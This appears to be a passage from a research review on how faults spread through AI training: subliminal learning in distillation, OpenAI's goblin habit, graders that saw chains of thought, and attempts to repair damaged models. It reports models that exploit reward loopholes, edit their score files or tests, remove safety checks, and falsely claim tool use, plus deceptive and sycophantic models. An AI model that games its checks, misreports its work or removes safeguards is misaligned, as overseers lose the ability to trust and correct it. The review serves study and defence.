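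The trait may take a fairly simple form inside the model. Telling the teacher to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. The student then learns a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that students did not pick up preferences that steering vectors failed to produce, such as those for raccoons and giraffes.

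Transfer can also be inexact. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with a favourite colour also made students more likely to choose similar colours, sometimes more than the teacher's own favourite. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's exact fault could therefore miss a related one.

### Transfer between different models

Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not change the preferences of a student built on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud told Brodsky that developers therefore need to worry about the effect only in "a limited number of settings".

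Later work makes this boundary less sharp. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant, though possibly small, transfer through numbers between small models with different starting parameters, and between the Pythia and OLMo families. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes work on "phantom transfer", in which some behaviours crossed model families and survived filtering and paraphrasing. One reason may be the type of prompt, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer across models is possible when prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

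An LLM judge can also transmit a trait through its scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's preference reached the student under ordinary GRPO. The judge gave slightly higher scores to certain strings unrelated to the preference, and training the student to make those strings more likely also strengthened the preference in the student. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model, so using one model as both student and judge carries more risk of transfer.

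### Conditions under which transfer fails

The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer was typically absent when they trained all the parameters, but often strong with LoRA or with explicit penalties on how far the model changes. More data also strengthened it. Penalties on change are a common safeguard, but they can make this problem worse.

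*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. It also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so the cause of Cloud and colleagues' main results is uncertain. Askin and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, so their percentages may overstate the risk for a developer who trains every parameter.

Complex traits are harder to transmit, at least with a prompted teacher. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompting the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed for a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". The misalignment experiments show that fine-tuned teachers can pass on something broader than a favourite animal. Still, a general tendency towards harmful answers may be easier to transmit than a specific false belief, such as a wrong theorem.

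### Filters and other defences

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that Cloud and colleagues had failed to remove every meaningful reference to the traits, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could identify the trait behind them no better than chance. The researchers also found no signs of the traits when they checked by hand and with LLM classifiers. The same data did not affect Qwen, which is stronger evidence against Hickok's suspicion, because a meaningful reference to owls should influence any capable model.

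Content filters can still remove wrong solutions, explicit bad advice and visible verbal habits, but they are much less likely to remove a trait that depends on which of two equally harmless tokens a teacher produces more often. The same difficulty arises with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students trained on records of safe actions that the researchers had cleaned of suspicious keywords, yet they still acquired the teacher's unsafe preference among actions.

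Paraphrasing the data replaces many of the teacher's tokens, but its effect on trait transfer depends largely on which model does the paraphrasing. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text while preserving its meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases picked up two of the five preferences strongly, two weakly and one not at all. A model with a fault can therefore introduce that fault into clean text by paraphrasing it. Using an unrelated model is more promising in principle, although phantom transfer survived some paraphrasing defences.

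Other defences try to identify the data that passes on the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compared methods that estimate how much each example or token contributes to a trait. Removing divergence tokens worked best for most animal preferences and models. But finding these tokens requires comparison teachers with different traits, and these are difficult to obtain without knowing which trait to look for. Methods that scored whole examples worked well for some models and animal preferences and poorly for others.

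In a third approach, inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with a prompt that explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, then later removes the prompt. If the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to make it a permanent part of the model. This has reduced subliminal transfer, but *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* notes that the reduction can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait.

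*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) claims to offer a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of traits without harming performance on the intended task. Its tests covered animal preferences, which passed to students through all eight new types of training data. The strength of transfer varied, and when students trained on summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. The method would need to work on misalignment or reasoning errors before developers could rely on it.

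Inspecting the student may be easier than inspecting its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified acquired traits from the changes LoRA made to the student, without access to that data.

### Whether learned cheating passes on

The misaligned teachers in these experiments were made that way on purpose. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM Research tested a fault that models learned during RL. *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the four training tasks with loopholes that the team built. In one, a model graded its own answers and faced only occasional audits. In another, the model could edit the file that held its score.

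Models found and exploited the loopholes without being told to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned a student on the outputs of a teacher that had become good at cheating, and the student cheated more often. A fault that starts in a flawed reward can therefore reach a second model through distillation, even though the second model never trained on that reward.

The student may have imitated examples of cheating in the teacher's data, since IBM Research describes no attempt to remove them. The result therefore does not establish that the transfer was subliminal. Chen warns that such "bad genes" could pass to future generations of models. Testing that would require a longer chain of models, with and without filtering the data.

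### Training a model on its own family's output

DeepSeek-R1 met the main condition for subliminal learning, because R1 and the model that wrote its reasoning data both came from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If the first RL stage had given that earlier model an unwanted trait, selecting only its correct answers might not have kept the trait out of R1.

DeepSeek's six smaller students had different base models from R1. This should have made hidden transfer less likely, and may be one reason they rarely repeated R1's censorship in the largest test.

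For a developer in DeepSeek's position, the teacher's history matters as much as the quality of its solutions. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine where models and data came from, as well as how models behave. A teacher that exploited its reward during RL is a risky source of data even on problems where it did not cheat. A checkpoint from before the cheating began, or a teacher with a different base model from the student's, would be a safer choice, provided it can solve enough of the problems.

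Outside data can pose the same risk. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give an open model a hidden goal and publish useful training data that the model wrote. If someone else fine-tuned the same base model on this data, their model might acquire the goal. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

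A developer can test for hidden transfer by training two small students on the same filtered solutions, one built on the teacher's base model and the other on an unrelated base. Each student needs a control trained on solutions from a teacher without the trait. If only the first student becomes worse than its control, hidden patterns specific to that base are the likely cause. If both do, the filter probably missed something visible in the solutions. The test requires questions that reveal the trait, which a score on mathematics problems will not reveal.

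## OpenAI's goblin metaphors, a reward error that crossed model versions

OpenAI's released models started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, and the habit grew over several versions. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced it mainly to a reward for a playful writing style. Nobody had deliberately introduced the trait, unlike in most experiments on hidden traits, where researchers gave the teacher a trait and then looked for it in the student. The habit did little harm, but it is unusually easy to track because a developer can count how often a model writes "goblin".

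### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

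The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that the words were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI told the model to be an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

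OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first noticed the pattern. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tried the new model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. Users saw more goblins and gremlins from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting.

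### How OpenAI found the cause

The Nerdy prompt could explain why goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses, but not why they became more common with each release. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. With help from Codex, it compared RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, invite goblins and may also tend to get higher or lower scores.

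The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the rollouts with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. A reward unaffected by such words would do so in about half.

OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were or which RL method it used. If the method compares answers with one another, as GRPO does, even a slight preference for goblins could have a large effect, just as a judge's slight preference for long answers can.

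The comparison doesn't show whether the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in general, which is what the reward was supposed to favour. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same answer and scoring both versions, but it reports no such test. The result would affect the remedy, because a reward that favours whimsy in general will encourage some other whimsical word once the goblins are gone. OpenAI did find other creatures that had become tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

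The company then looked at why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions under the prompt tripled from 20 to 60 per thousand responses, mentions without it might triple from 0.25 to 0.75. Goblins would still be far more common in Nerdy responses.

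OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so it concluded that the habit had transferred to the rest of the model's behaviour. This is plausible because a model uses the same parameters with and without the prompt. It also fits Yue and Vance's finding that a preference for long answers spreads to new questions while a single wrong answer mostly does not. Goblin metaphors, like extra length, can be added to almost any answer, whether it is about philosophy or a software bug.

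OpenAI does not report a second training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have made the conclusion firmer. If some other reward or dataset had also encouraged mentions of goblins, they could have risen by the same proportion in both conditions. Its explanation is still the most likely, since OpenAI had found a specific reward that favoured the words.

### From rollouts to the next model's training data

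Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for SFT, and OpenAI thinks that this helped the goblins spread. The loop it describes works as follows:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain goblins.
2. RL makes such answers more likely, so more rollouts contain goblins.
3. Some of the rollouts become SFT data.
4. SFT trains a model to reproduce that text, including the goblins.
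5. The model then produces goblins more readily, so later rollouts contain more of them.

The SFT step can speed up the RL step by giving it more goblins to reinforce. If a goblin appears in one rollout in 10,000, only about 0.16% of groups of sixteen rollouts will include one. If SFT raises the rate to one in 100, about 15% of groups will, so a reward that favours goblins can reinforce them in almost a hundred times as many groups.

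OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The company does not say how many there were, how many came from earlier models, or what share of GPT-5.5's habit they caused. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI knew about the faulty reward, so the model may also have trained on that reward directly. Either the data or the reward could explain the increase over GPT-5.4.

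Two more training runs could test the explanations separately. One would keep the faulty reward but remove the creature words from the SFT data, and the other would keep those words but remove the reward. If goblin metaphors stayed common only in the first run, reusing old rollouts would have little effect.

How long the habit would last after the reward was removed depends on the relative size of the two effects. Suppose SFT on old rollouts gives each new model 60% of its predecessor's goblin rate, and RL with the faulty reward then multiplies the rate by 2.5. Goblins become 1.5 times as common with each version, or about 3.4 times as common after three. If the developer removes the reward but keeps reusing rollouts, the rate falls to 60%, 36% and 22% of its original level over the next three versions. But if another reward still slightly favours whimsical language and multiplies the rate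 by 1.7, the rate stays about the same.

These numbers are invented, but they show why finding goblins in the SFT data does not establish that the data alone could have kept the habit going. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, misalignment weakened as it passed from teacher to student, and verbal tics may weaken too.

### What the correction changed

OpenAI removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Both measures affect only models trained afterwards. Mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking after mid-March, but OpenAI attributes this to the retirement of the Nerdy personality. That changed which prompt the model received, but not its parameters.

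For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a Codex instruction that forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless it is clearly relevant to the user's request, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The rule appears twice in a set of instructions more than 3,500 words long, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the rule for users who enjoy the goblins, which implies that the habit is still in the model.

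Filtering by word is a reasonable way to remove a habit of using particular words, though it would miss the hidden traits that passed through lists of numbers. The filter also has to separate the habit from normal uses of those words. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, and a model still needs to be able to discuss pigeons when a user asks about them.

Users continued to see goblin metaphors after OpenAI published its explanation. In early May 2026, ChatGPT began producing sentences such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" while a writer for TidBITS was using it to prepare a presentation. He listed eight examples from the conversation, but they do not show how common the metaphors were, since a model that has used an image once is likely to use it again in the same conversation. The Codex instruction would not have applied to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

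The habit is hard to test for. Shortly before OpenAI's explanation appeared, *goblin mode 24 hours later* described an informal test of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The tester asked each model for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and topics for a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin in 60 attempts, although half of them included the Codex instruction. GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" as its favourite word in eight of ten attempts without that instruction.

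The tester took these results as evidence that RL had not caused the habit, because a habit learned that way should have appeared in the answers. OpenAI's later findings make that inference look wrong. GPT-5.5 used goblins as metaphors in longer conversations, and a one-word answer is too short for a metaphor. Gizmodo's *never talk about goblins* describes chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote "goblin" to its user several times in one day. To find out whether a correction has worked, a developer therefore needs to test the kind of conversation in which users noticed the problem.

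OpenAI's report ends with GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether the correction worked on a model trained entirely afterwards. Some evidence about newer models' verbal tics in general comes from the marketing company Graphite, which gave the models summaries of 10,000 articles written before ChatGPT existed and asked them to write the articles again. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* reports that Graphite found 13,000 expressions that were at least twice as common in the models' versions.

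Some well-known tics had almost disappeared. OpenAI's Astra used 88% fewer long dashes than the human writers. But certain phrases that correct a mistake nobody had made were more than 100 times as common in its writing as in theirs. Greg Druck of Graphite says the total number of tics stays about the same, because companies remove the most obvious ones and others appear. The study did not trace the tics to particular rewards, so the new ones may have different causes from the goblin metaphors.

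### Graders that could see the reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a potentially more serious reward error, in which some graders used in RL had mistakenly received models' chains of thought. Developers read chains of thought for signs of cheating or other unwanted intentions. They generally try to keep this text from graders, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could make the reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

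Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error affected about 8% of RL episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the report gives no percentage for them. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

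OpenAI found the error by building a system that detects when graders can see the reasoning, then running it on past training runs. By then it had released the affected models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of that model's rollouts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, received a draft of OpenAI's analysis before publication.

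OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to their scores. Results on a test of how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the error had not changed Instant's result on this test.

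Redwood Research mostly agreed. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. It was still concerned about effects too small or rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. Even graders that never see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of answers if their prompts differ slightly, so a comparison between graders could miss an effect on 1% of scores.

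A small percentage of scores can still affect a lot of training. If GPT-5.4 Thinking's RL involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, and access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, those scores would cover 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also deliberately showed graders the reasoning in experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any released model. The properties it measured in the reasoning did not change. Redwood found this convincing for those properties but noted that others might change faster. It put the chance that training had made the models leave out rare but important evidence of bad intentions at roughly 3%.

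Redwood's judgment also depends on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI added information to its analysis at Redwood's request but kept the scale of its RL secret for commercial reasons. Redwood wrote that the analysis would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable evidence.

### Why the errors went unnoticed

Redwood Research was more critical of Anthropic. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples. Anthropic discovered that error but did not find the larger one in time to protect Mythos Preview. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and setting up a fairly reliable check for later models about two weeks.

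One check it suggests is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If an error affects a fraction $f$ of the examples, the chance that a sample of 100 misses it is

$$(1-f)^{100}.$$

At 8%, the sample would miss the error about once in 4,000 attempts. At 1.5%, it would miss the error 22% of the time, and at 0.01%, 99% of the time. The check works only if the person reading the examples knows that graders should not see the reasoning. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a rollout and checks whether the score changes.

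The goblin metaphors were harder to catch with this kind of check because the grader received the right text but gave some of it higher scores for a reason nobody had intended. OpenAI notes that no evaluation score fell and no training measurement jumped when the habit appeared. The company learned of it from users and employees, who noticed it only because "goblin" was such an odd word. A reward that made answers slightly more flattering, or slightly less likely to mention a risk, might not attract any complaints.

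### How old rewards can reach new models

Anthropic says that it also used transcripts from previous models to train Mythos Preview at an early stage. Those models had learned in the same way from older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect pressure it knows of on how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks, but it does not measure the effect.

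Redwood Research thinks this kind of reuse could affect the reliability of a model's reasoning more than OpenAI's brief grading error did. It is moderately concerned that faults will be hard to fix in future models if developers train those models largely on the output of earlier, flawed ones. OpenAI could search its SFT data for "goblin", but a developer has no word to search for if an old reward has taught a model to leave something out of its reasoning. The developer may have to go back to transcripts from before that reward or train a comparison model without the affected model's output.

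## Attempts to correct a model after faulty training

In several experiments, researchers have damaged a model on purpose and then tried to reverse the damage. The results vary widely. About 120 good examples almost eliminated one fault, while 50,000 examples only partly repaired another.

### Damage from popular social media posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four small language models on posts from Twitter (now X). People wrote these posts, so the study is evidence about how hard damage is to repair, not about the effects of AI-written data.

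The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. After training on the posts, every model had a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 20 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when it had to reason step by step. It also became worse at finding information in long texts and more likely to follow harmful instructions.

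| Test of Llama 3 8B | Original | After control posts | After junk posts | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | about 60 |
| Long texts (RULER) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | about 85 |
| Risk score for harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | about 79 |

Training on the control posts caused about a quarter as large a loss on the science questions, so training on any tweets did some harm. The damage also varied between models. Qwen2.5 7B lost only 4.6 points on the same questions.

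GPT-4o-mini sorted the wrong answers by type of failure. After junk training, 84% of Llama's failures contained no reasoning before the answer. In others, the model planned several steps and then skipped some of them. These failures resemble the style of the posts, which rarely contain step-by-step reasoning.

### How much the repairs recovered

The last column of the table comes from the gaps that Xing and colleagues report between the original model and the best repaired ones. They trained the damaged models on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, followed by SFT. The Alpaca examples helped more. The best repairs recovered about 61% of the loss on long texts and 36% of the increase in risk, but only 14% of the loss in reasoning.

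Prompting Llama to reflect on its mistakes did not solve the problem either. When it criticised its own reasoning, it skipped fewer steps but gave more wrong answers than before. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also corrected facts and logic, so this doesn't show that Llama still had its old ability. By contrast, a model that refused to name state capitals could still name most of them once it was unable to reply "I don't know".

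Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. They have good evidence that low-compute, general-purpose training did not undo it, but weaker evidence that nothing would. They tested the repairs on Llama, which had lost far more reasoning accuracy than Qwen2.5 7B. Alpaca contains few long worked solutions, so it may be poor training for a model that skips steps. Fine-tuning on good chains of thought would have been a more direct test.

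### The compression argument

Corrections might not last if, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this property elasticity.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text $x$ in approximately

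$$\sum_{k} -\log_2 p(x_k \mid x_0,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training that improves prediction therefore also improves compression, and one can treat a model as a limited store that holds several datasets in compressed form.

Suppose the store holds a large pretraining dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ and a small fine-tuning dataset $\mathcal{D}_2$, and a developer adds a little new data. The model now fits both of the old datasets less well. Let $\Delta_i$ be the increase in the KL divergence between the model and dataset $i$. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

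$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta_2 .$$

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, training on new data disturbs what the model learned in fine-tuning about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The researchers compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, which stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It treats a model as a tree of possible responses stored to a limited depth, and it assumes that the frequencies in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. It also assumes that the model trains on all the data together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes later, when the model no longer trains on its pretraining data. The factor of 1,000 is therefore not a prediction for any real model.

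### Measurements of models reverting

Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected answers from each. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets.

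That pattern is consistent, but some differences are tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The training loss also includes the entropy of the text, so it can be lower just because one checkpoint's answers are more predictable. A lower loss therefore doesn't prove that the model tends to return to its earlier state.

In the second, more informative test, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but their safety scores fell faster during the unsafe training and ended up lower. Most of the fall came early, and then the scores levelled off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The early fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

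The later data in this test directly opposed the earlier training, so the result shows that a small amount of opposing data can undo a correction, but not that corrections fade during unrelated training.

Under this theory, further training should easily remove a fault that comes from a few thousand fine-tuning examples. When a fault comes from pretraining, as with the reward models that favoured love or freedom, a small correction is easier to undo than the fault.

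The junk posts seem to contradict this, because they made up a very small dataset and yet the damage lasted. They may have disrupted what Llama had learned in its own instruction training, which was also small compared with pretraining. Further training might then restore the general language model but not its tendency to reason carefully. Neither study tested this explanation.

### A fault that about 120 examples almost removed

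Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in a narrow area makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects, was much easier to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then measured how often it gave malicious, illegal or unethical answers to 44 unrelated questions.

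Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although the faulty training had nothing to do with health. Either repair took about 2% as many examples as the faulty training.

A likely reason is that the bad code strengthened something the model already had. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If bad training mainly strengthens such a feature, a little good training may be enough to weaken it again.

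Other researchers have found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four models and brought the rate of misalignment close to its original level. Steering changes the model's activity while it runs, so the developer has to keep applying it.

### What the repair left behind

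On a broader set of tests than the 44 questions, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, but some did not return to their original level within 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good data unrelated to the original fault can therefore stop it from spreading to other behaviour while removing less of the fault itself than related data would.

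Whether correction works also depends on the starting model. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o without safety training that sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made misaligned answers up to three times as common. Training on error-free data does not necessarily correct a fault, since the data may contain nothing that counteracts it and the training may weaken whatever was suppressing it.

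The researchers do not claim that light fine-tuning can fix all misaligned behaviour. They also did not report training the repaired model on other tasks afterwards to see whether the misalignment returned.

Research on preventing misalignment gives some reason to check whether a correction lasts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study by Ustaomeroglu and Qu that penalised misaligned features during harmful training. The penalty worked at first, but the model became misaligned despite it during a second pass through the data. A stricter method in the same paper, which blocks the relevant direction completely, still worked after a second pass, though two passes are a short test.

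### Cheating that the usual test did not detect

The misalignment in these experiments came from deliberately bad examples. Wang and colleagues also studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat during RL on programming tasks. Its grader did not detect when the model altered the tests meant to check its code. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

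The cheating model and the honest copy both scored 0% on the 44 questions and differed only in more specific tests. The cheating model more often claimed to have answered questions that required tools it did not have. It was also more likely to remove safety checks when they conflicted with its task, such as making a program run faster. Both tendencies grew during training. GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating showed the same two tendencies and also invented more facts about events after its training data ended.

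The cheating version of GPT-4o would have passed the standard test before any repair, so passing it could not show that a repair had worked. An internal measurement was more sensitive, since the toxic-persona feature was more active in this version than in an honest one. The researchers did not try to undo the cheating, for example by replacing the weak grader and continuing RL. That experiment would show directly whether a fault caused by a bad reward disappears when the reward improves.

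### Automated repair of ten faults

For their repair experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that released models already had, instead of introducing faults deliberately. These included deception, social bias, reward hacking, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

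AI agents did the repair work, in this order:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the fault.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a training method and wrote a program for it.
3. Another model checked the program for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The program trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
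5. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the fault, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts.

The search for each fault lasted up to 48 hours. On each test $b$, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the repair closed:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

If a model's score on a test rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the repair has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. Closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another gives 40%. If the model fails to improve on even one test, the mean is zero, so a method cannot win by fixing only the easiest test.

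The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test that the agents never saw. This unseen test matters because methods developed on a single test did not generalise. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In most cases the agents built the training examples from the faulty model's own answers, so repair does not always require a better teacher model.

The agents' fixes were only partial, however. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. In side experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The comparison with people is uneven because each person submitted an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

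Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that a related system reduced both political bias and sycophancy. This is encouraging for correcting faults like those in DeepSeek-R1, if developers have a fair test of political bias.

### Side effects of the repairs

Chen and colleagues tested every repaired model on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score on any of these tests was below the original model's. All ten chosen repairs passed.

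Even so, the instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. These drops passed the check because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count.

Each drop by itself could be noise. But if the repairs had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance that all ten would fall would be $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000. The results are not fully independent, because they share questions and some of the starting models, but the pattern still suggests that the repairs caused a real decline. A test with ten times as many questions would shrink the margin of error by a factor of about 3.2.

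Repairs can also interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to be more consistent can strengthen its existing misaligned tendencies. So when they tested the method on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, they treated all ten faults together and rejected any repair that made one of them significantly worse.

In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached an alignment score of 65% with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 chose data to raise that same score, which covered only the ten faults.

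### Whether the faults return

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks. This is a serious gap because a developer who fixes a model will usually keep training it. Wang and colleagues' result has the same limitation.

To test a repair convincingly, researchers would start with two copies of a model and give only one the faulty training. After repairing that copy, they would put both through the same RL on ordinary tasks and measure the fault in each. They should also test compressed versions, because compression brought back the censorship that Perplexity had removed from a model distilled from R1. If the fault became more common in the repaired copy than in the other, the repair had only hidden it.

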